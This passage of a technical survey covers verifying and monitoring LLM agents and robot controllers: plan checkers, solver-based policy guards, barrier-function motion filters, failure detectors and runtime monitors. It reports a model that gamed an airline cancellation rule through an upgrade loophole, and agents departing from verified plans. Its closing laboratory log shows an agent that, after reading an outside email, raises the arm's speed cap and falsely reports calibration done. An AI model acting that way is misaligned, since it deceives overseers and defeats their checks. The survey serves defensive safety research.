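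In their survey, Dantas and colleagues estimate that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and they found no study that model-checked tasks with hundreds of actions. The range is only a rough guide, because they attribute it to Ramani and colleagues, whose paper gives no range and illustrates the method with stages numbered up to 10.

Checkers can handle much larger systems if the description contains less detail. In several popular frameworks, developers define an agent as a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from the code of four frameworks and checks it before the agent runs. To test whether a person must approve every use of a sensitive tool, the program deletes all the approval nodes and searches from the start. If it can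 still reach the tool, that path bypasses approval. For rules about order, it builds the product of the graph and the rule's automaton, as in the heating example.

AgentProof checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. This is plausible because 5,000 nodes and a three-state rule give at most 15,000 pairs of a node and a rule state. In a set of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects, such as a branch that led nowhere, and 55% violated a policy requiring human approval. Xavier and colleagues built the workflows to test the tool, so the percentages don't indicate how common these problems are in practice.

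The graph contains no data, such as whether a vessel is full, so the program treats every branch as possible. This can cause false alarms, but it cannot hide a path that exists in the graph. Extraction is less reliable, because in one framework the program infers the type of some nodes partly from their names. It might therefore classify a node called `human_review` as a person even if the node approves everything automatically. Xavier and colleagues have not yet tested whether an attacker could design a harmful workflow that passes the checks.

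A fixed graph also helps little with the laboratory agent, which decides what to do after reading Dana's email. Its graph might be one model node and one tool node connected in a loop, which permits filling, checking and heating in any order. A rule about order would therefore fail on this graph, just as it does when the model may choose any action. Some frameworks can also change the graph during a run, for instance by adding another agent. The earlier result may then no longer hold, so the program has to check the new graph.

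### Soteria: proving each plan before the agent acts

Another option is to have the agent write a complete plan and to verify it before the first tool call. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this and then checks every call again as the agent works.

Soteria starts from a *contract* for each tool, consisting of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. A contract for `pour` might require a positive volume and guarantee that the target vessel contains that volume afterwards. Rules about sequences are separate formulas over the record of calls. The heating rule would read

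∀h: Heat. ∃c: CheckFull. c ≺ h ∧ c.vessel = h.vessel ∧ c.result = full.

The formula requires that before every heating call h, a check c of the same vessel has returned "full". He and colleagues use a formula of this form for an airline's AI agent, which must check that none of a reservation's flights has already taken place before it cancels the reservation. Formulas can also restrict where a value comes from. The airline's refund amount must derive from a reservation the agent has looked up, and a laboratory could require every volume to derive from the protocol file.

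The agent writes its plan as a *guarded transition system*, which is a graph of stages. Each transition between stages makes at most one tool call, and conditions called guards determine which branch the plan takes. In an example from the paper, a plan looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if the result is 24 or less. Soteria rejects the plan because the path to the cancellation doesn't include a check for flights already taken.

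The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each stage s, Soteria constructs a formula Σ(s) that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have at that point. Dafny then has to prove that:

- every call satisfies its precondition, Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v), where g is the guard, v the arguments and P the precondition;
- at least one guard is always true, Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so the plan cannot get stuck;
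- at every end point, the calls made on the way there satisfy all the rules.

These formulas can cover infinitely many values because they don't list each case separately. Two branches with the guards "volume ≤ 50 ml" and "volume > 50 ml" cover every volume, including 3.72 ml, so the engineer doesn't have to divide volumes into ten levels. The proof covers the calls and their stated effects, but not the arm's continuous motion while it carries them out.

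If a proof fails, Soteria returns the failed condition to the language model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. After that, the agent proceeds with the plan that passed the most checks. Plans cannot contain open-ended loops, so the repaired heating program, which refills until the vessel is full, would need a fixed number of attempts.

Standard procedures become *sub-plans*, which Soteria verifies once and reuses. A larger plan calls a sub-plan like a single tool, and its proof relies only on the sub-plan's contract. A sub-plan for filling a vessel might guarantee either a confirmed full vessel or a safe stop, and the proof of the larger plan would not involve the pump. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan length from 11 stages to 8. Dafny verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without.

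The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also checks each call at run time. A monitor adds the proposed call to the record so far and blocks it if the updated record would break any rule. The agent then consults the remaining steps of the plan to find an alternative. In a stricter mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point.

After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they disagree, because the proof assumes the postcondition holds. This can be too late for a robot, which may already have dropped a vial.

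### How much the proofs contributed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer, and 43 involving files, documents and a terminal. They used four language models and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table compares Soteria with the best of four alternatives in each setting: three runtime guards and the same model with no guard.

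| Model | Airline: best alternative / Soteria | Retail: best alternative / Soteria | Files and documents: best alternative / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

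With Soteria, the agents broke no rule in any task, which He and colleagues report as 100% conformance. The best alternative in any setting reached 93%. However, the monitor enforces the same 98 formulas that the researchers used to measure conformance, so it should score 100% if it works. The score doesn't show that the formulas express the companies' policies correctly. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers compared them with each policy by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

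The monitor contributed more to the perfect score than the proofs did, because agents still departed from verified plans. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unverified plan, 10 times when Dafny checked the plans, 12 times with sub-plans added, and never with the monitor. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 27, 24, 22 and 0.

The plans seem to have helped the strongest model, Opus, complete more of the airline and retail tasks. Its completion rate, including tasks where it broke a rule, rose from 64% without a guard to 88% with Soteria on the airline tasks, and from 53.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks. Without a plan, it often gathered all the necessary information and then handed the customer to a human agent. On the file and document tasks, though, its completion rate fell from 30.2% to 18.6%, and Haiku's fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. The table above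 doesn't show these drops because many of the unguarded completions broke a rule.

Most of these figures come from one attempt per task. The researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions of each plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% (95% confidence interval 46.3% to 55.3%), while AgentSpec, a monitor that applies hand-written rules without a verified plan, averaged 48.0% (45.5% to 50.5%). The benefit of planning over monitoring alone therefore remains uncertain for that model. None of the tasks involved a robot.

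### Checking one call at a time with a solver

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used formal logic to check tool calls without asking the agent for a plan. Their system intercepts each proposed call and passes it to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The formulas express the company's policy, the facts known so far and the claim that the policy permits the call. If they cannot all be true, the system blocks the call and returns the conflicting formulas to the agent, which may revise its choice up to three times.

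The researchers ran 50 airline tasks four times each. With the checker, the share of invalid calls among those that changed data fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Task success rose slightly, and the agent became more consistent. Its success rate fell by 26% when it had to complete the same task in all four runs instead of one, compared with 40% without the checker.

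Winston and colleagues probably measured something different from the Soteria study, which may be why their results look much weaker than Soteria's zero violations. They report precision and recall, which suggests that they compared calls with the benchmark's expected calls. For Soteria, He and colleagues counted violations of their own formulas.

The method itself also has weaknesses. Z3 reasons exactly, but it relies on facts that another language model extracts from the conversation. If that model extracts "the vessel is full" from a mistaken message, Z3 will approve the heating. Missing facts can cause the same problem, because the system tests whether the call *could* comply. If nothing records whether the agent has checked the vessel, Z3 can treat the check as done. A stricter system would block any call that could break the policy, but it would also stop more harmless calls.

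Checking each call separately also cannot establish that the agent will be able to finish its task. Such a check might allow the agent to open ten vials of a solvent that evaporates, then block the pour because nobody has emptied the waste container. Verifying the whole plan beforehand can reveal this problem before the agent opens the first vial.

### Keeping large descriptions manageable

*Abstraction refinement* is the usual name for adding detail to a coarse description only where a false alarm requires it. Suppose the bench has ten vessels. A full description records whether the agent has confirmed each one, which gives 1,024 combinations. The first, coarse description records none of this. To be safe, it has to allow every run that the full description allows, so it treats any vessel as possibly unconfirmed.

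The checker searches the coarse description and finds an apparent violation, in which the program checks vessel 3 and then heats it while it is unconfirmed. It then replays those steps in the full description. If the replay succeeded, the violation would be a real fault in the program. Here the replay fails, because the program reaches the heating step only after the check has confirmed the vessel. The checker adds the fact "vessel 3 is confirmed" to the coarse description and searches again. If the program heats only vessels 3 and 7, the process ends with two facts and four combinations of their values. The reduction in combinations is smaller when the agent can heat any vessel, because the checker may then have to add most of the facts back.

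*Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides a system into parts and verifies each on its own, using a stated assumption about the others. For the laboratory, an engineer might prove two claims:

- The arm keeps within its speed limit, assuming that `robot_config.yaml` does not change during a motion.
- The office software never changes that file while the arm is moving.

The second claim supplies the assumption the first one needs, so together they prove that the arm stays within its limit. The checker never has to combine every state of the arm with every state of the office software. For ten instruments with 20 states each, it would search ten small descriptions, each with some extra states to track the assumptions, instead of the 10¹³ combinations.

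The second claim has to hold for everything that can write to the file, including the agent's shell. The engineer would probably need to lock the file during motions. The lock would also have to stop a chemist from editing the file on another computer, because her edit would invalidate the proof.

The guarantees for the parts must also not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the office software relies solely on a signal to detect that the arm is moving, and the signal is reliable only while the file stays unchanged. Both guarantees could then fail at the same moment. The argument is sound if each guarantee depends only on the other having held at earlier steps, because then neither can be the first to fail.

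Soteria's sub-plans apply a similar idea to successive procedures. Otherwise, there is little evidence of how well either technique works for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues list both as research directions, including contracts between segments of a long plan and between separate agents.

### When the rule is wrong

The results of all these methods apply to the formula they receive, which may differ from what people meant. Dantas and colleagues cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models translate written tasks into a formal planning language. Of the planning problems produced by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 96.1% were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. For temporal logic, the survey gives figures from 44.4% to 86.1%, depending on how the tool resolved ambiguities.

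These percentages come from older models and few benchmarks, and the survey gives the Planetarium figures a very low confidence rating. Current models may translate much better, but the newer evidence is indirect. Ramani and colleagues measured whether GPT-5's formal descriptions led to the right verdict on a plan, not whether the descriptions were right. Some descriptions passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Both 2026 policy checkers still relied on people to correct the formulas.

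Winston and colleagues report that when a language model translated the policy directly into formulas, they contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. Returning the errors to the model fixed the syntax, but the result was only 50 to 60 lines long and omitted many essential rules. A commercial tool from Amazon Web Services then produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95% of the policy by a language model's estimate. But one formula allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking without forbidding later cancellations. In logic, "if recent, then allowed" is also true when a booking is old and the system allows the cancellation anyway, so Z3 approved calls that the policy was meant to prevent.

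An agent can also satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In one of He and colleagues' unguarded runs, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which qualifies for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The policy does not permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the run full credit. The formula that He and colleagues list for cancellation eligibility only requires some earlier lookup to show a business-class cabin, so on its own it would accept the same trick if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

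Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by writing rules directly in terms of tool names and arguments. This removes one source of error, but someone still has to choose the right rule. The heating rule in this section, for example, has a gap. An agent can fill the vessel, confirm that it is full, pour everything out and switch on the hotplate. Both the automaton and the formula accept this run because a confirmation came before the heating. To close the gap, the engineer can make the automaton return from "confirmed" to "unconfirmed" whenever the agent pours from the vessel. A model checker would never have reported the problem, but testing the original rule on short runs that a chemist had already labelled safe or unsafe could have exposed it with just these four actions.

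## Proofs, safety filters and failure detectors for robot motion

A guard can enforce the heating rule because a vessel is either confirmed full or not. The arm's motion during a single call is harder to describe because the position, speed and liquid level change continuously while `pour` runs. A proof has to cover every moment of the call.

### Discrete decisions and continuous change

A *hybrid system* combines discrete decisions with continuous change. The laboratory's pump is a simple example, because a program switches it on or off, and while it is on, the level in the vessel rises according to an equation. The arm is more complicated, because different equations apply when the gripper is empty, holds a vial or touches the bench.

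An engineer would like to know whether such a system can ever reach a bad state, such as an overflow. A search can always answer this for a plan with finitely many states, but the question is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A continuous quantity can store unlimited information in its decimal places, so even fairly simple hybrid systems can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger et al., 1995) identified a restricted class of hybrid systems for which an algorithm can always answer the question, and showed that the question is undecidable for slightly more general systems.

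Verification tools therefore usually calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. Suppose the pump delivers 1 ml a second, accurate to 5%, and runs for 50 seconds. The vessel then receives between 47.5 and 52.5 ml. If its capacity is 55 ml, the tool has proved that it cannot overflow. If its capacity is 52 ml, the region includes an overflow, so the tool cannot prove that the vessel is safe, although most runs would not overflow.

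Uncertainty also builds up. After ten fills into a large tank, the total could be from 475 to 525 ml, unless a scale measures it along the way. Contact between objects adds more possible outcomes. When the gripper closes on a vial, it may hold the vial, miss it or knock it over, and ten such contacts have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of outcomes.

### Verifying the neural network itself

Verifying a VLA's neural network means showing that its output has some property for every input in a given range. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once an engineer fixes which units are passing numbers on, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns, too many to check one by one.

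*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Its method avoids checking many on/off patterns by deciding a unit's state only when the proof depends on it. Katz et al. applied it to aircraft collision-warning networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters.

Verification tools have improved a lot since then. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, in its benchmarks. But the vision-language backbone of π0.5, an openly available VLA that several recent studies use, has 3 billion parameters, about 22 times as many.

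The competition's questions are also much narrower than a laboratory's. A typical one is whether limited changes to a single picture can change the network's answer. The laboratory would need to cover every picture in which a hand is near the arm, and nobody can write down that set as ranges of pixel values. The network's commands also affect the next picture, so a proof about a whole run would have to cover thousands of successive calls to the network.

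Engineers usually put a *safety filter* between the network and the motors instead of proving the network itself safe. The filter is a small program that changes or replaces a motor command just before it runs, to keep the hardware within safe limits. As with the guard on the hotplate, the proof that the filter works has to hold for any command the network produces.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

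Most of the recent filters for VLAs use a *control barrier function*. This is a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. For an arm moving straight toward a wall, h can be the remaining distance. The filter then enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. If the arm approaches the wall at speed v, the distance shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the arm may move at 100 cm/s when it is 50 cm from the wall, at 20 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, and at 2 cm/s when it is 1 cm away.

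If the VLA outputs a speed of 40 cm/s at a distance of 10 cm, the filter sends 20 cm/s to the motors. A 15 cm/s command passes unchanged. Even if the arm always moves at the limit, the distance after t seconds is h(0) × e^(−2t), which never reaches zero. An arm that starts 10 cm away is still 1.35 cm away after one second and 0.18 cm away after two.

A real controller holds each command for a short time Δt. Moving at the limit for that long leaves a distance of (1 − αΔt)h, which cannot become negative if αΔt is at most 1. With 20 commands a second and α = 2, αΔt is 0.1.

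A whole arm needs one such condition for each protected part and each obstacle. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the VLA's output among those that satisfy all the conditions.

The result depends on several assumptions, which the wall example can illustrate:

- **Sensors.** If the sensor reads 1.5 cm too far, the arm approaches a point 1.5 cm inside the wall. The engineer can subtract a margin, but needs to know how large the error can be.
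- **Braking.** The condition treats the arm's speed as something that can change at once. Suppose the arm carries a full, open vessel and cannot brake harder than 15 cm/s² without spilling. From 20 cm/s, it needs 20²/(2 × 15) = 13.3 cm to stop, so 20 cm/s is too fast at a distance of 10 cm.
- **Available commands.** If the obstacle is a hand approaching at 50 cm/s, the condition at 10 cm becomes v + 50 ≤ 20, so the arm has to retreat at 30 cm/s. If there is a shelf just behind the arm, no command avoids both.

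### A verified controller to fall back on

The *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), backs up an untrusted, complex controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller does the normal work, and a switching program hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm.

Suppose the arm moves toward a wall at 40 cm/s and the simple controller can brake at 100 cm/s². The arm needs 8 cm to stop. If the switching program checks the distance every 50 milliseconds, the arm can travel another 2 cm between checks, and the sensor may be off by 1 cm. The program therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the measured distance is still at least 11 cm. The calculation involves only distance and speed, so an engineer can check it for every combination of the two, however the VLA behaves. A barrier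 filter would instead slow the arm gradually and leave the VLA in control.

Simplex requires a state in which the system can safely remain. An arm above an empty bench can simply stop, but stopping in the middle of a `pour` leaves the vial tilted and emptying. A stopped arm may also hold solvent over a hotplate or pin someone's hand to the bench. Cutting the power can make some grippers drop what they hold, and a humanoid robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall on someone.

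In these cases, the simple controller needs a short procedure, such as turning the vial upright, moving it away from the hotplate and then stopping. The engineer has to verify that procedure too, including when a failed sensor or joint caused the switch.

Some published filters have no such controller. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one that executes the VLA's original command when no command satisfies the barrier conditions. The robot therefore loses its protection when an obstacle is closing in and there is nowhere to retreat.

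### Results of recent filters

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a barrier filter that protects the whole arm and any object it holds. The filter uses depth sensors to map occupied space in three dimensions, then solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the temperature in an evenly heated room with cold walls. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the space between obstacles, so it can serve as h. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

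The researchers tested it on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot moves household objects around obstacles. Each method ran 1,600 episodes:

| Method | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS, an earlier filter that protects the end of the arm | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, so the two were about equal on tasks completed without a collision. When the filter did not protect the held object, the share of episodes without a collision fell sharply, to 76.7%.

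There would have been no collisions if the assumptions behind the proof had always held. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to obstacles the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a flaw in the simulator, whose invisible collision shapes can push the arm off its path. They also ran the filter on a real arm, which placed a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball got in its way. This shows that the system can run fast enough on real hardware, but not how often it fails.

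Agarwal's filter uses a camera to track a moving hazard and protects the gripper, wrist and forearm. In simulation, it reduced the share of episodes in which the hazard was moved by even a millimetre from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task completion hardly changed. The share of episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. A small real arm made contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Agarwal presents these reductions as test results rather than a guarantee, because the proof assumes a stationary hazard of exactly known shape and a controller that never pauses between commands.

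A filter can also keep the arm safe but leave it stuck. It pushes the arm away from an obstacle without guiding it around, and the VLA may not know how to continue from a position that was not in its training. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) added a preferred route around the obstacle to the optimisation problem while keeping the barrier condition strict. Completion without a collision rose from 47.2% with AEGIS (151 of 320 episodes) to 49.7% (159 of 320), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

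Another approach applies the barrier condition while the VLA is still generating the action. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task completion on SafeLIBERO. The completion figure does not show that this method beats VLPSA, because results vary with the test procedure. For example, AEGIS avoided collisions in 64.7% of episodes in Park and colleagues' tests, 69.3% in Agarwal's and 73.0% in Wilkinson and colleagues'.

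### Detecting that a task is going wrong

A safety filter can keep the arm away from obstacles, but it does not detect when the arm has picked up the wrong vial. Learned failure detectors use examples of earlier runs to estimate whether a run is likely to fail. There is no proof that these detectors recognise every failure, so engineers have to measure their accuracy by testing.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector, a very small second network that turns a VLA's activations (the numbers the VLA calculates on the way to a command) into a failure score. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs, labelling only each run's outcome. On tasks outside the training set, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.78, so a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

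SAFE sets its alarm threshold using conformal prediction, which takes the scores of known successful runs and finds a threshold that new successful runs will exceed at most, say, 5% of the time. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble those used to set the threshold. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies what to do when they differ, as they might after someone rearranges the laboratory.

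*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure detector for π0.5 that needs only successful runs for training. A linear formula uses the model's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. The detector compares this estimate with 1 − t/μ, where t is the elapsed time and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 40 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 30 seconds. If the formula estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the detector raises an alarm if this score exceeds its threshold.

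In simulation, the AUROC was 0.91 for Progress Probes and 0.92 to 0.93 for two versions of SAFE. That measure leaves out how early the alarm comes. With each detector set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the following shares of failed runs had triggered an alarm by each point in the episode:

| Detector | 25% of episode | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
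| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, judging each moment separately | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier moments | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, estimates a robot's progress from video. All four detectors missed at least 23% of failures, and most alarms came in the second half of the episode. The first alarm from Progress Probes came, on average, 60% of the way through the episode. If a vial tips over at 40%, an alarm at 60% is too late to prevent the spill. *FailureSpot* (2026) measures this delay more directly by comparing the time of the alarm with the labelled start of the failure.

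On a real arm, Progress Probes did worst on the task most like laboratory work, pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Its AUROC for telling normal moments from failed ones was 0.26, and the two versions of SAFE scored 0.33 and 0.38, all worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spills can happen by chance during normal movements and take up little of the image, so the activations may hardly change. The figures are unstable, with only 20 runs per task. A probe trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same pouring runs.

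Pre-VLA, by contrast, checks commands before the robot executes them. It takes as input the instruction, the camera images, the arm's position and the next five proposed actions. Sun, Guo and colleagues (*Pre-VLA*, 2026) trained it on part of a set of 1.28 million short action sequences from simulation, using labels based on a critic, a network that predicts future reward. A bad label therefore means that the actions make success less likely, not that they are necessarily harmful, although collisions and dropped objects do lower the score.

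In tests, Pre-VLA passed 2% of the bad sequences and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. If only 5% of sequences are bad, as in the original data, about half of the sequences it rejects are good. After a rejection, the VLA proposes another sequence, up to five in total. If Pre-VLA rejects all five, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted value. Average task success in simulation rose from 30.8% to 37.6%, so the method helps select better actions. It is weaker as a safety measure because the robot still acts after five rejections.

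### Why a slow judge cannot check every command

At 200 motor commands a second, a check on each command has only five milliseconds. The published times below come from different computers, but the gaps between them are large:

| Check | Time | Commands issued meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0.026 ms | less than 1 |
| SAFE | 0.12 to 0.18 ms | less than 1 |
| Agarwal's barrier filter | 2.0 ms | less than 1 |
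| Pre-VLA, for five actions | 184 ms | 37 |
| Robometer | 550 ms | 110 |
| Vision-language model that names the hazard for Agarwal's filter | 1,146 ms | 229 |

If Robometer checked all 120,000 commands of a ten-minute run one after another, it would need 66,000 seconds, or more than 18 hours. 110 copies running in parallel could keep up, but each verdict would still arrive 0.55 seconds after its command. An arm moving at 20 cm/s travels 11 cm in that time. The robot could wait for each verdict before moving, but it would be acting on images more than half a second old.

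Checking several commands together helps at lower speeds. The VLA π0 predicts 50 actions at a time and executes five before planning again, according to *FailureSpot*. At 20 actions a second, five actions last 250 milliseconds, so a 184-millisecond check fits if the VLA can plan during the check. At 200 actions a second, five actions last 25 milliseconds, which is too short for the check. Approving all 50 actions at once would allow more time, but at 20 a second, the last action would run two and a half seconds after the image it was based on, and a chemist could reach the bench in that time.

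Engineers therefore run different parts of the system at different rates. On the real arm running VLPSA, the VLA plans 10 times a second, the obstacle map updates 40 times a second, and the filter corrects commands 150 times a second. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 cm between map updates, and the safety margin has to cover that distance.

A more detailed map would slow the system down. Dividing a cube 2.4 metres wide into one-centimetre cells gives 13.8 million cells, which Wilkinson and colleagues took 262 milliseconds to process. Using three-centimetre cells overall and one-centimetre cells only around the task reduced this to 637,000 cells and 8.5 milliseconds. Agarwal saves time by calling the slow vision-language model only once, at the start of an episode, to name the object the arm must avoid.

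### How a plan checker and a motion filter fit together

An agent that handles chemicals needs both a motion filter and a plan checker. The motion filter works with positions and speeds, so it cannot distinguish a vial of water from a vial of bleach. The plan checker can apply rules about the contents but assumes that the arm carries out each action as described.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans that a language model makes for a robot. A separate language model, which does not see the user's possibly malicious prompt, uses general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings to write specific rules. For example, it might turn "do not block emergency exits" into a temporal-logic rule about one particular doorway. A conventional program then compares the proposed plan with these rules and changes the plan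 if it conflicts with them. Under attacks designed to make the robot misbehave, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92% to less than 2.5%.

The *RoboSafe* monitor also runs its rules as code. One rule checks whether the object in the gripper is a knife, fork or hammer. In the paper's tests, the monitor reduced risky outcomes by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives. But both systems, like the Z3 checker for airline policies, rely on a model for the rules or facts that the code uses.

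In the laboratory, a plan checker might allow `pour` only after the agent has read the vial's label. The proof of the rest of the plan relies on the contract for `pour`, which the filter and the fallback controller must enforce. The contract could require that the arm stay clear of people and that the call end with either the liquid in the flask or the vial upright and the arm stopped. If a hand blocks the way and the arm stops, the plan needs a branch for an unfinished pour, or the agent may go on to heat an empty flask.

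The filter also depends on the plan. It normally keeps the arm away from every object, but the gripper has to touch the vial it picks up. VLPSA therefore removes the target from its obstacle map, and it currently takes the target's identity from the task description. If an email tricked the laboratory agent into naming the wrong object, the filter would stop protecting that object. Agarwal found a related error in 6 of 624 episodes, when the vision-language model misidentified the hazard and the filter guarded something else. The barrier calculation cannot detect these errors because it covers only the shapes it receives.

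### The dispute over guarantees about the physical world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of the effects that people accept; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

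The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers every action within the world model, including those that only an attacker or a more capable AI would think of. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI could write a long proof and a small, trusted program could check it. People would still have to review the world model and the specification.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has an accurate enough model of the physical processes behind the most serious threats, such as the effect of a new molecule on the human body. Even with a perfect model, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. In the laboratory, the missing details might include the wear on a gripper pad, the contents of a mislabelled vial and what the chemist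 will do next.

One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. The proof about the wall needs only a minimum braking force, and the one about the pump only a maximum error of 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by including world models that leave some quantities uncertain without assigning them probabilities. Engineers can also simplify the surroundings, for example by running the arm inside a locked cell so that the proof does not depend on where the chemist walks.

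But someone still has to measure the limits, and a worn pump may exceed its 5% limit. Limits wide enough to cover every possibility can also make the robot useless. For example, if a hand might approach at 2 m/s from any direction, the barrier condition with α = 2 lets the arm move toward a place where a hand might be only while the arm is more than a metre away.

The robot could also compare the world model's predictions with its sensor readings and switch to a safe controller when they disagree. This would work for a pump that gradually loses accuracy, because a scale can reveal the change before a vessel overflows. It would not help with a vial that suddenly slips from the gripper. The safe controller would also have to work in conditions the model had just predicted wrongly.

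Dickson's objection is much weaker for claims about distances, speeds and forces in a locked cell, because engineers can measure these quantities and enforce many of the limits with hardware. VLPSA's remaining collisions show that even a proof about distance is less dependable on a cluttered table, where the cameras can miss an obstacle. Engineers have no comparable quantity to measure for a claim such as "no mixture that the agent prepares will harm anyone". They could prove that the agent mixes only combinations on an approved list, but the proof would depend on chemists having approved the right combinations and on every vial being labeled correctly.

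## Monitoring the whole action sequence while the agent runs

Unlike motion filters and plan checkers, a monitor can record what has happened in every channel, so it can detect that the agent raised the arm's speed cap shortly before a pour, and block the pour.

### One run and a small state

The laboratory agent could produce about 10⁹⁹ sequences in 30 steps, but a monitor has to follow only the one that is happening. Suppose the laboratory has this rule: the arm may move only if a check has found `robot_config.yaml` identical to its starting copy and nobody has edited the file since. In temporal logic, an engineer can write it as

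G(motion → (¬edited S checked)).

G means "at every step". S means "since", so ¬edited S checked is true if a check has succeeded and no edit has followed it.

The monitor stores the truth of that expression as one yes-or-no value, c. After each event, it calculates

c = checked ∨ (previous c ∧ ¬edited).

Before the run, c is "no". A short log from the laboratory then gives:

| Time | Channel | Event | c | Verdict |
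|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:02 | Tool call | Compare the file with its starting copy: identical | yes | |
| 9:00:05 | Motor command | Pick up vial 3 | yes | allowed |
| 9:00:20 | Tool call | Open an email from outside | yes | |
| 9:00:26 | Tool call | Raise the speed cap in the file | no | |
| 9:00:31 | Text | Tell the chemist that calibration is complete | no | |
| 9:00:34 | Motor command | Pour from vial 3 | no | blocked |
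| 9:00:48 | Tool call | Restore the file | no | |
| 9:00:50 | Tool call | Compare again: identical | yes | |
| 9:00:55 | Motor command | Pour from vial 3 | yes | allowed |

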